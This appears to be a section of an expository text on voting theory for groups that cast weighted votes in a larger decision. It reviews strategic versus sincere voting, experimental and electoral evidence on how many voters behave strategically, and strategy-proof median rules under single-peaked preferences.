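Under plurality, majority voters have trouble pooling their information. If they split their votes according to what each of them knows, the result reflects their combined knowledge, but the minority may win. If they all back one alternative, they beat the minority but don't pool what they know. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2012) finds that both kinds of equilibrium coexist.

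Approval voting lets a voter support any number of alternatives. In this section's first example, approving both *a* and *b* is worth 0.58, compared with 0.44 for a vote for *b* alone, because the voter also helps *a* against *c*.

The 2008 working paper gives an example in which 40 percent of voters support *C*. Another 36 percent favour whichever of *A* and *B* is really better, and the remaining 24 percent favour the other. If this 60 percent majority splits its votes under plurality, *C* wins. Under approval voting, about 57 percent of the majority approve both *A* and *B*, so the better alternative wins with 49.7 percent approval, ahead of the other with 44.5 percent and *C* with 40 percent.

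This is the only equilibrium in that model. If *A* or *B* falls too far behind, more majority voters approve both, because the weaker one might turn out to be the better choice. Once both are safely ahead of *C*, voters can approve only one, which reveals what they know.

The remedy works only if enough members are open to persuasion. According to a formula in the working paper, several equilibria reappear when the share of the majority who will always prefer *A*, or always prefer *B*, exceeds a limit. This limit is about 18 percent of the majority with a minority of 25 percent, and only 3.4 percent with a minority of 40 percent. Bouton and Castanheira expect few such voters when a majority is choosing between two similar candidates, but a party with long-standing factions could easily have more.

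### How the internal rule changes the pivotal event

In a decision with two stages, a member's vote passes through the internal rule before it affects the result. Under winner-take-all, it matters only when the group's own vote is tied or nearly tied, and then it moves the whole block. Let t(x,y) be the chance that *x* and *y* are level in the group's own vote, and let V(x) be the member's expected utility if the group gives its entire weight to *x*. A vote for *x* is worth

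the sum, over every other alternative y, of t(x,y) × ( V(x) − V(y) )

This is Myerson and Weber's formula with V in place of u. Members need to predict which alternatives will be close in their own group's vote and, to know V, what the other groups will do.

Under the proportional rule, each member moves a small amount of weight, such as 0.006 of a vote in a group with 1,000 members and six votes. This amount can affect the outcome only if two alternatives are almost level in the larger decision, so the original formula applies, with p(x,y) referring to the totals across all groups. A tie within the group has no special importance, so a member whose opinions are in a small minority there may still be pivotal, which is very unlikely under winner-take-all.

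The internal rule can also affect whether members vote at all. Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2008) compared winner-take-all with a system in which two parties share power in proportion to their votes. Turnout was higher under winner-take-all when the parties had similar support, but lower when one had a larger base. This suggests that members of lopsided groups may have more reason to vote under a proportional internal rule, although the two settings differ because the top-level rule still picks one winner.

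Members of a group that uses instant runoff have more pivotal events to consider. *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) distinguishes ballots that elect a candidate directly from ballots that change the winner indirectly, by changing which candidates are eliminated.

### The three-group example with strategic members

In the earlier example, group 1 has six votes. Of its members, 60 percent rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 percent rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. All members value their second choice at 0.6. In case 1, which has probability *p*, only *b* can beat *c*, and it needs more than two of the six votes. In case 2, only *a* can beat *c*, and it needs more than five.

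#### Winner-take-all

| The block goes to | Result | Expected utility for supporters of *a* | Expected utility for supporters of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *c* in case 1, *a* in case 2 | 1 − p | 0.6(1 − p) |
| *b* | *b* in case 1, *c* in case 2 | 0.6p | p |
| *c* | *c* in both cases | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has a reason to vote for *c*, so the block will go to either *a* or *b*. Each member can vote for whichever of these destinations they prefer, as in a decision with two alternatives. Supporters of *a* prefer the block to go to *b* when 0.6p > 1 − p, or when *p* is above 0.625. Supporters of *b* prefer it to go to *a* when *p* is below 0.375. Between those values, everyone votes sincerely and *a* gets the block.

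Only some of the supporters of *a* need to switch. They make up 60 percent of the group, so if a sixth of them vote for *b*, the two alternatives tie at 50 percent, and if more than a sixth do, *b* gets all six votes. Above 0.625, every supporter of *a* has the same reason to switch, and none of them needs to know how many others will.

Strictly, *p* should be the probability of case 1 given that the group's vote is tied. If *a* tends to be popular in groups 1 and 2 at the same time, a tie in group 1 is a sign that *a* is doing worse than expected. Case 1 is then more likely, and a strategic member should switch to *b* sooner.

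#### The proportional rule

The supporters of *b* control 2.4 of the six votes, enough to elect *b* on their own in case 1. The supporters of *a* control 3.6, too few to elect *a* in case 2. As long as the supporters of *b* vote together, how the others vote between *a* and *b* does not affect the result.

As a faction, the supporters of *b* want to stay together whenever *p* is above 0.375. Below that, they would rather help elect *a* in case 2, which requires more than seven twelfths of them to join the supporters of *a*.

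The following table gives the average payoff in group 1, assuming that like-minded members can coordinate.

| *p* | Winner-take-all, sincere | Winner-take-all, strategic | Proportional, sincere | Proportional, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.228 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.532 |

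At *p* = 0.7, a group that assumed sincere voting would expect the proportional rule to give it more than twice as much as winner-take-all. With strategic members the two rules do equally well, because under winner-take-all the members vote so that the block goes to *b*. At *p* = 0.3, the proportional rule would do worse than winner-take-all if members voted sincerely, but strategic voting makes the two equal.

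The choice of rule still matters when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625, because members then vote sincerely under both rules. As before, winner-take-all is better up to 0.525, and the proportional rule is better above that. At *p* = 0.6, if the block goes to *a* instead of *b*, each supporter of *a* gains only 0.04, while each supporter of *b* loses 0.36. Winner-take-all still sends the block to *a*, because 60 percent of members support it. Strategic voting lets a majority correct a choice that is bad for itself, but gives it no reason to consider the minority's loss.

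Coordination matters more under the proportional rule. Suppose everyone in a large group expects all the other members to vote for *a*. Then *a* leads *c* by one vote in case 2, while *b* trails *c* by two in case 1, so the race between *a* and *c* is much more likely to be close. Even a supporter of *b* then does best by voting for *a*. The group gets 0.84(1 − p), which is only 0.252 at *p* = 0.7. The supporters of *b* could avoid this outcome by switching together, but none of them can do so alone. Winner-take-all avoids this problem in the example because each member's choice between *a* and *b* does not depend on how they expect the others to vote.

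#### Approval voting among the groups

Approval ballots inside group 1 would help no more than ranked ballots, but approval voting in the larger decision would solve its problem. If group 1 could give its full weight of six to both *a* and *b*, and the other groups voted as before, the totals would be:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6 | 14 | 10 | *b* |
| Case 2 | 11 | 9 | 10 | *a* |

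Group 1 would get the best attainable result in both cases. At *p* = 0.5 its average payoff would be 0.80, compared with 0.42 under winner-take-all and 0.38 under the proportional rule. But the groups would have to agree to change the top-level rule, and groups 2 and 3 might then vote differently too.

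## Choosing a voting assumption from experiments and elections

A group that compares internal rules has to decide how many of its members to treat as strategic. Published estimates range from about 1 to nearly 90 percent of voters, largely because researchers measure two different things.

### Strategic voters and insincere votes

A strategic voter's best choice is often a sincere vote, so the share of voters who are strategic differs from the share who vote insincerely. In the three-group example under winner-take-all, all strategic members of group 1 vote sincerely at *p* = 0.5, but at *p* = 0.7, 60 percent of them have a reason to vote insincerely.

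In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated that 63.4 to 84.9 percent of voters in Japanese general elections were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of those strategic voters voted for a candidate other than their favourite. Insincere votes therefore came from roughly 1 to 4 percent of all voters. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can lead to several outcomes in their model. They also depend on the details of the estimation. In a 2010 draft, they put the strategic share at 75.3 to 80.3 percent and the insincere share of that group at 2.4 to 5.5 percent.

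For a group choosing a rule, the share of strategic voters is more useful than the share of insincere votes. The share of insincere votes depends on how many people had a reason to abandon their favourite in a particular election, and a new rule may change that. If 3 percent of a group's members vote insincerely under one rule, far more could do so under another.

### Laboratory elections

In a laboratory, experimenters can set people's preferences by paying them according to who wins. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) used electorates of 14 people with three candidates. Four people earned $1.20 if *A* won, $0.90 if *B* won and $0.20 if *C* won. Another four had the payoffs for *A* and *B* reversed, and the remaining six earned the most if *C* won. If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, *C* wins with six votes, although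 eight of the 14 like *C* least.

In one session, which had no polls, 28 participants voted 24 times and were randomly divided into two new electorates each time. When supporters of *A* and *B* voted for one of those two candidates, they chose their favourite 57 percent of the time and their second choice 43 percent of the time. This insincere voting helped them little, because *A* or *B* needed seven of the majority's eight votes to beat *C* outright, and voters who switched from *A* to *B* largely cancelled out those who switched from *B* to *A*.

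Polls gave the majority a way to agree. Forsythe and colleagues found that *C* won significantly less often when a poll came before the election, and also when the same voters shared a history of earlier elections. *A* and *B* tied in 11 of the 48 polls in one session. After those ties, 70 percent of their supporters voted for their favourite and 22 percent for their second choice, a return to mostly voting for favourites.

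How voters coordinate may depend on the voting rule. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), Forsythe and colleagues found that two candidates usually dominated under plurality, while close three-way races were common under approval voting and Borda. By the end of a series of elections, most votes within a group fitted a single equilibrium, but which equilibrium it was varied between groups.

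#### A majority with incomplete information

Bouton and colleagues tested their theory of divided majorities with 432 participants in groups of 12. A computer secretly selected a blue or a red jar, and each participant saw one ball drawn from it. In the main treatments, the ball matched the jar's colour two thirds of the time. The group then voted for blue, red or gray, and the computer added seven or nine votes for gray. Each participant received 200 euro cents if the selected jar's colour won, 110 if the other jar's colour won, and 20 if gray won. Each group voted 100 times.

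The following table shows the percentage of each kind of ballot in the last 50 rounds. A few ballots for gray make up the rest.

| Rule | Votes for gray | Colour of own ball only | Both blue and red | Opposite colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7 | 90.9 | Not allowed | 8.9 |
| Plurality | 9 | 59.3 | Not allowed | 40.7 |
| Approval voting | 7 | 71.9 | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| Approval voting | 9 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 5.0 |

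Under plurality, how groups voted depended on the size of the minority. With seven votes for gray, a group whose members each voted for the colour of their own ball could expect about 153 cents each, almost as much as the 155 they would get by always voting for the same colour. With nine votes for gray, members who voted for the colour of their own ball could expect only about 70 cents each. All six groups that faced the larger minority ended up voting for a single colour.

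In the first round, 94 percent of voters chose the colour of their ball, and the groups took between 21 and 83 rounds to reach a point where one colour won consistently. Yet five of the six groups settled on the first colour to receive more than half of their votes, which happened in the first or second round.

These groups also show that the share of insincere votes can be a poor measure of coordination. In the last 50 rounds, 89 percent of their votes went to the colour the group had settled on. But 59 percent of votes matched the voter's own ball, because that ball was often the group's colour. An observer who saw only the balls and the votes could therefore mistake a highly coordinated group for a mostly sincere one.

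Under approval voting, participants approved both colours less often than predicted by the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same strategy. In that equilibrium, 36 percent of ballots approve both colours against the smaller minority and 70 percent against the larger. Bouton and colleagues noticed that many people always approved both and many others never did. If members specialise like this, theory predicts 25 and 58 percent, much closer to the observed rates. Because the average combines two kinds of voter, a model in which every member is strategic a quarter of the time may be a poor substitute for one in which a quarter of members are always strategic.

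Participants made fewer mistakes under approval voting than under plurality, even though it gave them more options. Against the smaller minority, 3.7 percent of approval ballots in the second half departed from the best response to the equilibrium, compared with 9.1 percent under plurality. Majority voters also earned more under approval voting in every treatment, and in a later version of the paper Bouton and colleagues call the gains substantial. But the 12 voters had identical interests and 100 chances to learn, while a party's members may disagree about what they want and choose a leader only once every few years.

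#### When the best vote is harder to find

In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (2010), Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues gave their 734 participants opposing interests. Most sessions had 21 voters, each with a different position from 0 to 20, and the larger sessions had about 63. Five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Participants voted four times in a row under each rule and saw the results after every election. For one election drawn at random, they received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's.

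Van der Straeten and colleagues counted how many votes each theory predicted correctly. The "top three" theory assumes that people vote for whichever of the three leading candidates they like best.

| Election in the series | Plurality, sincere | Plurality, strategic | Two rounds, sincere | Two rounds, strategic | Two rounds, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68.7% | 53.8% | 74.3% | 53.8% | 64.2% |
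| Second | 54.8% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% | 70.6% |
| Third | 48.7% | 74.6% | 58.1% | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| Fourth | 44.7% | 86.7% | 54.9% | 63.2% | 75.6% |

These percentages are not shares of strategic or sincere voters, because the two theories often predict the same vote and each percentage covers only the votes for which that theory makes a single prediction. A sharper test uses the cases where the sincere and strategic votes differed. Under plurality, participants chose the strategic vote in 499 of 642 such cases, or 78 percent. In the first round of two-round elections, they did so in 56 of 147, or 38 percent.

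The strategic vote in a two-round election can be hard to find. Take a voter at position 7, who earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the centrist at 10 wins and 13 if the candidate at 14 wins. The centrist would win any runoff. A runoff between the other two would be even, so it is worth (19 + 13)/2 = 16 to this voter, less than the 17 from the centrist. The voter should therefore help the centrist reach the second round instead of voting for the candidate at 6. Moderate voters facing this kind of choice voted strategically only 19 percent of the time. Under instant runoff, where the calculation is even harder, participants voted sincerely.

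People may also coordinate when they have no need to. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019), in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, observed similar levels of coordination under plurality and two-round voting, even where sincere voting was an equilibrium only with two rounds. They concluded that the desire to coordinate was partly irrational. The two experiments used different preferences and candidates, so we can't infer from them how people vote in two-round elections in general. But both suggest that people follow simple rules of thumb that only sometimes match the strategic vote.

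#### What voters know about each other

Voters also need to know which alternatives have support. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *Multicandidate elections*, compared electorates that knew how preferences were distributed with electorates that did not. People mostly voted sincerely when they lacked this information, but when they had it, they coordinated overwhelmingly on one candidate, who won almost every time. This supports Myatt's explanation that strategic voting is limited in many real elections because voters are unsure which challenger is stronger.

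Most of these experiments have a minority candidate whom the majority wants to defeat. *Information and strategic voting* instead uses elections with no such candidate and frequent majority cycles, in which voters can vote insincerely to secure their second choice. A model in which voters respond to incentives but make mistakes partly explained how support for a voter's favourite affected the decision to vote strategically.

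### Evidence from real elections

Researchers cannot set voters' preferences in a real election, but they can compare places with different rules. In Brazil, cities with more than 200,000 voters elect mayors under a runoff system, while smaller ones use plurality. Thomas Fujiwara compared cities just above and just below this threshold in *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and Duverger's Law*. He found that plurality causes voters to abandon the third-placed candidate for the top two, especially in close elections. Differences in the number of candidates or their parties did not explain the result.

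This is strong evidence that the rule changes votes, because cities just above and below the threshold should otherwise be similar. But it measures the effect of changing the rule, not the share of voters who are strategic, because someone who would abandon a hopeless candidate under both rules does not contribute to the difference.

Voters can use past results to decide which candidate to switch to. Anagol and Fujiwara (2016), in *The Runner-Up Effect*, compared candidates who narrowly took second place with those who narrowly missed it in Brazil, India and Canada. The runners-up were substantially more likely to run in later elections and to win them, while finishing third instead of fourth made no difference. In their model, the effect arises because voters use the runner-up label to coordinate.

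Some voters stay with a weak candidate. In French two-round elections, a third candidate can reach the second round with votes from at least 12.5 percent of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud (2017) compared races in which a third candidate just qualified with races in which one just missed. Some of the third candidate's voters would otherwise have abstained. Others would have voted for one of the top two, but chose the third candidate even when that candidate was very unlikely to win. In a fifth of the races, their choice caused the top-two candidate ideologically closer to the third to lose.

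Pons and Tricaud infer that a large fraction of voters care more about expressing a preference than about making their second choice win. The Brazilian and French results are compatible, because some voters can abandon a third candidate while others stay. Together, the results are evidence against assuming either that no voters are strategic or that all of them are.

#### How voters respond when an insincere vote pays

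Surveys can connect individual votes to preferences. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, used ratings of the parties from the British Election Study to estimate how much each respondent would gain from voting insincerely:

τ = expected utility from the best insincere vote − expected utility from a sincere vote

In the earlier example, a vote for *b* was worth 0.44 and a vote for the favourite, *a*, was worth 0.14, so τ is 0.30. It is negative for the voter who cared less about *b* and did better by voting for *a*.

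Eggers and Vivyan measure strategic behaviour by comparing the two situations:

Strategic responsiveness = share casting the best insincere vote when τ > 0 − share casting it when τ ≤ 0

The result is 1 if everyone is purely strategic and 0 if everyone always votes sincerely. If half of voters switched from their sincere vote when doing so helped them, and a tenth switched when it did not, the result would be 0.4. Subtracting the second share keeps protest votes and mistakes from being counted as strategic votes.

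In the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, around half of voters cast the correct strategic vote when the incentive to vote insincerely was largest. This share is much higher than the 1 to 4 percent in Japan because it covers only people with a strong reason to switch. Older voters responded more to this incentive than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, but education made little difference. In Canada, by contrast, better educated voters tended to be more strategic, and so did richer ones, according to the Munk School's *A new study by Peter Loewen in the Journal of Politics* (2021).

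The British figures describe how people voted but not why, so a voter who follows a friend's advice counts as strategic if the advice is good. The calculation also treats party ratings as utilities and relies on a model of which results were likely.

Eggers and Vivyan suggest why many people stay with their favourite. Someone who gets a benefit *b* from voting sincerely, and misjudges the incentive τ by ε, votes insincerely only if τ > b + ε. Spenkuch (2018), who studied mixed electoral systems, called the preference for voting sincerely a "sincerity bias". In a large electorate, τ is tiny because one vote rarely matters, so even a weak preference for sincerity can outweigh it. If this is right, members of a small committee should be more willing to abandon a favourite than voters in a large state.

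#### Voting to keep someone out

Strategic voting takes a different form when an election fills several seats. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are competing for two seats, and *A* and *B* are ahead. A close race for the second seat will then almost certainly be between *C* and one of the leaders. A vote for *B* can affect the result only if *B* is in that race, but a vote for *C* can affect it either way. Someone who ranks them *B*, *C*, *A* and strongly dislikes *A* may therefore vote for *C*, even though *B*, their favourite, is a serious contender.

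In *Kick-out Voting*, Katsumata and Noda (2021) looked for this behaviour in data from a British laboratory experiment, a Romanian election and Japanese elections. The experiment's 120 participants were randomly assigned payoffs for five parties. In its two-seat elections, the chance of voting for the runner-up instead of a leading party rose from 27.8 to 34.1 percent when the payoff from the least-liked leader fell from 156 to 104. In the Romanian survey, the chance rose from 30.7 to 43.1 percent when the rating of the least-liked leader fell from 5 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

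The experimental result is easier to interpret than the Romanian one because the payoffs were random, whereas other differences between voters could have affected the Romanian result. Neither figure is the share of voters who were strategic, but both show that checking only whether people voted for their favourite among the serious contenders can miss some strategic votes. The same incentive could arise in a group that has to divide its weight into whole votes. Dividing votes this way resembles filling seats, although the group's members would care about the winner of the larger decision.

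#### A recent information experiment

Beliefs about other voters can affect turnout as well as the choice of party. Just before Japan's October 2024 election, Kitamura, Takahashi and Yamada studied voters' reactions to a funding scandal in the ruling party (*Misperceived Social Norms and Political Accountability*, 2025). They told a random part of their sample that respondents, on average, thought 67 percent of others found the conduct unacceptable. This raised reported turnout by six percentage points and support for opposition challengers by seven, though some supporters of the ruling party rallied behind it in response. The experiment shows that publishing members' opinions can change who votes and how, but it did not measure insincere votes.

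### Applying the evidence to a group

Participants in these studies vote directly for candidates or parties, rather than through a group whose vote then counts in a larger decision. Researchers or the law set the voting rule, so none of the studies tests groups that choose their own internal rule. Any assumption about how members of such groups vote is therefore an extrapolation.

Sincere voting is a reasonable starting assumption for a first vote without polls, especially under instant runoff or another rule whose strategic incentives are hard to work out. For a large plurality election with regular polls, it is better to assume that only some members respond to the incentive to vote strategically. Britain's figure of about half is a possible starting value for that share among members with a strong reason to switch, but not among the whole group. Full coordination is most plausible in a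 small group that votes repeatedly, sees the results and has a lot to lose from splitting its votes. A party whose leaders tell members how to vote might also achieve it, though these experiments did not test that.

A group should also check whether its choice of rule depends on the exact share of members who switch when they have a reason to. In the three-group example, a strategic member of group 1 wants to switch from *a* to *b* at *p* = 0.7 and from *b* to *a* at *p* = 0.3. The table gives the group's average payoff when different shares of the members with a reason to switch do so.

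| Share who switch | *p* = 0.7, winner-take-all | *p* = 0.7, proportional | *p* = 0.3, winner-take-all | *p* = 0.3, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.252 | 0.532 | 0.588 | 0.228 |
| 10% | 0.252 | 0.532 | 0.588 | 0.228 |
| 50% | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.588 | 0 |
| All | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

Partly strategic voting can be worse than either fully sincere or fully strategic voting. At *p* = 0.3 under the proportional rule, if half the supporters of *b* switch, *b* receives 1.2 votes and *a* receives 4.8. That is too few for *b* to win in case 1 and for *a* to win in case 2, so *c* wins both times. The same happens whenever between a sixth and seven twelfths of them switch. An analyst who considered only the two extremes would miss this.

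Whatever the share of switchers, the proportional rule still does at least as well as winner-take-all when *p* is 0.7, and winner-take-all does at least as well as the proportional rule when *p* is 0.3. Group 1 can therefore choose between the two rules without knowing how many of its members are strategic, provided it has a good estimate of *p*.

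## Deciding whether the alternatives lie on a line

When the alternatives lie on a line and members prefer those nearer their favourite, a group can choose the median favourite, and no member can gain by misreporting. The group then does not need to know how many of its members are strategic. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out such a guarantee when members may hold any ranking. The median result holds when the group's choice is final. If the choice only directs the group's weight in a larger decision, members also have to consider the other groups.

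### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose a committee has to choose a tax rate of 20, 30 or 40 percent. A member whose ideal point is 20 would normally prefer 30 to 40, and one whose ideal point is 40 would normally prefer 30 to 20. A member who likes 30 best may rank the other two either way. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member likes the rate less as it moves away from their ideal point in either direction.

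| Ranking, best to worst | Single-peaked? |
|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 | Yes |
| 30, 20, 40 | Yes |
| 30, 40, 20 | Yes |
| 40, 30, 20 | Yes |
| 20, 40, 30 | No |
| 40, 20, 30 | No |

Both rankings that fail put the middle rate last. On a longer line, a member's last choice must also be one of the two ends. If we remove it, the next-to-last choice must be an end of the line that remains, and so on until one alternative is left. So *k* alternatives have 2ᵏ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026), in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences*, list all 8 for four candidates, out of 24 possible rankings, and all 16 for five, out of 120.

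Members have to agree on the order of the alternatives but not on the distances between them. One member may think 30 and 40 percent are almost the same, while another sees a large difference. Any single ranking fits some line, such as the one that runs from the member's best alternative to the worst, so the assumption restricts members' rankings only because the same line must fit all of them.

### The median ideal point

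Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median ideal point is a Condorcet winner. More than half the voters have ideal points at the median, *m*, or to its left. For any alternative *x* to the right of *m*, each of these voters either has *m* as their ideal point or has *m* between their ideal point and *x*, so they prefer *m* to *x*. The same argument applies in reverse to alternatives on the left. With an even number of voters there are two middle ideal points, and each beats or ties with every other alternative.

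Majority cycles are also impossible, because if we remove the winner, the remaining alternatives still lie on a line and have a winner. Calver and colleagues give an example with 211 voters and four candidates, *A* to *D* from left to right, who are the first choices of 50, 51, 90 and 20 voters. The median voter, 106th from the left, favours *C*, so *C* beats every other candidate. Without *C*, the median voter favours *B*, so *B* beats *A* and *D*. *A* also beats *D*, so the majority ranks the candidates *C*, *B*, *A*, *D*.

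Choosing the median can help a group avoid a bad plurality winner. In the earlier example, *a* won with 40 percent of first choices but had the lowest average payoff. Preferences in that example are single-peaked, and the median is *b*, which had the highest average payoff.

The median does not always have the highest average payoff, because it ignores how much members care. If three of five members rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and the other two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, the median is *a*. With a second choice again worth 0.6, *a* gives an average payoff of 0.60 and *b* gives 0.76. The Borda rule picks *b*, by 7 points to 6.

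### Why members report honestly

Suppose five members have ideal tax rates of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 45 percent, and the group adopts the median of the rates they report. If everyone reports honestly, the rate is 30 percent. The member who wants 20 cannot lower it, because even a report of 0 leaves 30 as the median. Reporting 40 would raise the rate to 35, which is worse for that member.

In general, a member whose ideal point is below the median can change the result only by reporting a rate above it, which can only raise the median. The reverse is true of members above the median, and a member at the median already gets their ideal point. The median rule is therefore strategy-proof.

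The average does not have this property. The average of the five ideal rates is 31, and the member who wants 45 could raise it to 34 by reporting 60.

Osborne proves a more general result that does not require the alternatives to lie on a line. Suppose honest ballots make *a* the Condorcet winner, and one member's false ballot makes *b* the winner instead. A majority of ballots ranked *a* above *b* before the change, and a majority rank *b* above *a* after it. The member must therefore have falsely ranked *b* above *a*, so he or she prefers *a* and loses by the change. The argument works if every combination of ballots that members are allowed to submit has a Condorcet winner; it is not enough for their honest ballots to have one.

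### Moulin's fixed votes

The median is not the only strategy-proof rule on a line. In 1980, Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules that also treat voters equally and are efficient. According to his theorem, as stated in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026), a group of *n* voters using such a rule chooses *n* − 1 fixed votes in advance, adds them to the voters' ideal points and takes the median of all 2*n* − 1.

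For example, three members may want rates of 20, 30 and 45 percent, with any rate from 0 to 60 allowed. The group then needs two fixed votes.

| Fixed votes | All five votes in order | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 60 | 0, 20, 30, 45, 60 | 30 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 20, 30, 45 | 20 | Picks the lowest ideal point |
| 60 and 60 | 20, 30, 45, 60, 60 | 45 | Picks the highest ideal point |
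| 25 and 25 | 20, 25, 25, 30, 45 | 25 | Picks 25 unless all members want more or all want less |

The fixed votes count like the votes of extra members who never change their reports, so the argument for honest reporting still holds. Because the real members outnumber the fixed votes by one, a rate that every member favours always wins.

A group can use fixed votes to protect the status quo. Suppose a group of five has a current rate of 25 percent and places its four fixed votes at 0, 25, 25 and 60. The rate then moves up or down only if at least four members want it to move in that direction.

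#### The case for the median itself

Nakada and Yoshimura also give a reason unrelated to strategic voting for preferring the median to Moulin's other rules. A group that asks only for ideal points does not know how its members rank the other alternatives. Nakada and Yoshimura therefore require that no rejected alternative could beat a chosen one in a majority vote, whatever the rest of the rankings might be. They also require that changes in the most extreme ideal points not change the result. The median is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions.

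These conditions cover missing rankings and extreme opinions, but not mistakes about ideal points in the middle. If the committee of five misread its median member's ideal point as 34 instead of 30, it would adopt 34.

With a weaker version of the first condition and some further requirements, a group may also use a rule that returns a range. For example, the committee of five could discard its lowest and highest ideal points and return the range covered by the other three, which is 25 to 35 percent. It would still have to choose a rate.

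#### Members who are indifferent

Some members may not care about the tax rate. Suppose one member wants 20 percent, another wants 40 and a third is indifferent. The group ignores indifferent members and chooses the median of the remaining ideal points, taking the lower of the two middle points when an even number remain. The result is 20. If the third member pretends to want 40, the median becomes 40, which benefits the second member without hurting the third.

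De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, look for rules that prevent such favours. They require that every level can win under some combination of preferences, and that no member or pair of members can misreport so that one of them gains and none of them loses. With three or more members, the only rules that meet both requirements are "target rules with a default". These rules choose a target if it lies between the lowest and highest ideal points, and otherwise the ideal point nearest to it, as in the last row of the table above. If everyone is indifferent, they choose the default.

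With a target of 30, the third member can no longer help the second, since the result is 30 either way. But the group has to agree on the target beforehand, and it no longer matters how many members want more or less than the target. That is a lot to give up to stop cheating that takes two people, when no member in the example could gain by acting alone under the median rule.

#### Working backwards from honesty to the line

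In *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026), Bhattacharya and Pramanik identify single-peaked preferences by how two voting rules behave, rather than by inspecting the preferences directly. With the alternatives ordered on a line, one rule picks the lowest reported ideal point and the other picks the highest. If each alternative is first in at least one permitted ranking, both rules are strategy-proof exactly when all permitted rankings are single-peaked.

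If even one member's ranking does not fit the line, that member can sometimes gain by misreporting under the lowest-report rule. Suppose a member ranks the tax rates 40, 20, 30, from best to worst, and everyone else reports 30. If this member honestly reports 40, the result is 30, his or her last choice. If the member reports 20 instead, the result is 20, which he or she prefers.

### How the assumption fails

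#### Ballots that do not fit the line

Even if members' true preferences are single-peaked, their ballots may not be, a problem that Penn, Patty and Gailmard raised in 2011. Suppose a group choosing a tax rate asks for full rankings, adopts the Condorcet winner, and keeps the current rate of 20 percent if there is none.

| Rank | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 40 |
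| Second | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Last | 40 | 40 | 20 |

If every member votes honestly, 30 wins, beating each of the others by two votes to one. But if member 1 submits the ranking 20, 40, 30, then 30 beats 20, 20 beats 40 and 40 beats 30. This false cycle leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, so the rate stays at 20, member 1's favourite.

Osborne's solution is for each member to report one alternative instead of a ranking, and for the group to choose the median of those reports. A group could also reject rankings that are not single-peaked, but *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out that this forces anyone whose true preferences are not single-peaked to misreport them.

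#### Members who dislike the middle

Some people would rather have a complete railway or none at all than a half-built one. Suppose the possible budgets are 0, 50 and 100 million. One member wants 0, another wants 50, and a third ranks them 100, 0, 50. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 50, the third member's last choice. That member can lower the result to 0 by reporting 0, so the median rule is no longer strategy-proof.

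Preferences are single-dipped if each person has a least-preferred point on the line and is happier the further the result is from it. This is common when a town must choose a site for a landfill, a prison or a transmitter, which people usually want as far from home as possible. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) explain in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* that a strategy-proof rule that picks one site and respects unanimity can choose only between the two ends of the line. This leaves the town with two alternatives, so it can vote on which end to use.

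Basu Mallik and colleagues also consider rules that may choose several sites. If each chosen site must be somebody's favourite, a strategy-proof rule that treats people equally uses two thresholds. It chooses one end when few people favour the other, and both ends when support for the other lies between the thresholds. It still cannot choose a compromise in the middle, even though some sites there may be efficient.

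#### More than one issue

A Condorcet winner is much rarer when the alternatives differ on two issues. Suppose three council members must decide how many million to spend on roads and on schools. Each prefers budgets closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance. The table gives these distances, with each budget written as a pair, spending on roads first.

| Member's ideal budget | Distance to (2, 0) | Distance to (1, 1) | Distance to (3, 2) |
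|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.61 |
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| (2, 3) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.41 |

The first and third members prefer (1, 1) to (2, 0). The second and third prefer (3, 2) to (1, 1), and the first and second prefer (2, 0) to (3, 2), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Osborne proves that with straight-line distances, a point is a Condorcet winner only if it is a median in every direction. That is, every line through it has at least half of the ideal points on each side, counting points on the line toward both. With three members, this happens only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. With a larger odd number, the winner must be at one member's ideal point, and the other ideal points must balance exactly around it. Charles Plott found this kind of symmetry condition in 1967. A small change in one person's opinion usually breaks it.

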